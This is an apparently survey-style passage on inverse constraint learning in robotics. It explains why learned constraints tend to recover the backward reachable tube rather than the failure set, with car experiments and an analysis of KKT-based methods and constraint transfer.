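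*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning tends to recover the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. In control theory, the failure set contains the states that have already failed, and the tube contains those states plus all others from which failure is unavoidable. The paper first shows that an expert who avoids only the failure set has the same optimal behaviour as one who avoids the whole tube, because the first expert must also stay out of the tube to avoid failing.

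The second result concerns a classifier trained to separate the states an unconstrained robot visits from those the expert visits. If the unconstrained robot visits every state with nonzero probability and the expert visits every state outside the tube, a perfect classifier marks exactly the tube as forbidden. Real experts don't cover the state space this thoroughly, but Qadri and colleagues argue that demonstrations of many tasks together can come close.

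Qadri and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars that avoid a round obstacle in a gusty wind, with about 200 demonstrations each. The agile car could reverse at up to 0.9, faster than the wind could push it, while the sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver calculated. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle, and they suggest that the difference between tube and obstacle has stayed hidden because researchers in this area commonly use agile robots.

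The difference matters when a learned constraint is transferred to another robot. A constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one keep an unnecessary distance, or may leave it no route. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that transferring constraints protects safety better than transferring reward corrections, since an oversized tube reduces performance but not safety. For the demonstrating robot, the tube can be more useful than the failure set, because a safety filter must act before failure becomes unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a barrier function for such filters in this way.

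KKT methods seem better able to distinguish the two sets because they model the dynamics explicitly. If a car brakes and stops against a wall, the dynamics multipliers propagate the effect of the wall constraint to earlier time steps, so the KKT conditions can account for the early braking without a constraint on speed.

But a constraint that forbids the tube explains the recording equally well. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the maximum braking. Avoiding the wall requires −d ≤ 0, and avoiding the tube requires v²/(2a) − d ≤ 0. The gradients of these constraints with respect to (d, v) are (−1, 0) and (−1, v/a). When the car stands still against the wall, v is zero and the gradients are identical. The same multipliers therefore satisfy stationarity with either constraint, and both constraints belong to the consistent set if the learner's formula allows them.

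Whether the learner can distinguish the wall from the tube depends on the choice of constraint state. Most obstacle constraints in the KKT literature depend only on position. If the learner is told that g has this form, it can rule out the tube, which also depends on speed, and recover the wall itself. If g may also depend on speed, the learner cannot tell whether g forbids a state 1 metre from the wall at 3 metres per second.

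CF-KKT loses this protection because its network takes the full state as input. Errors in its estimate of future reward may also lead it to learn parts of the tube. The lemma counts a variation that ends in a doomed state as infinitely bad, but in practice the estimate comes from an expert who never visited such states. If the estimate is too high, the method keeps a variation that speeds towards a wall without yet touching it and labels that variation's states unsafe. This error can't show up in the overlap score for the mazes, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated every position at zero velocity, where the tube and the obstacle nearly coincide.

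Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set, without restricting the formula, by collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. A state 1 metre from the wall at 3 metres per second would then count as safe if at least one of the robots could brake hard enough to stop in time.
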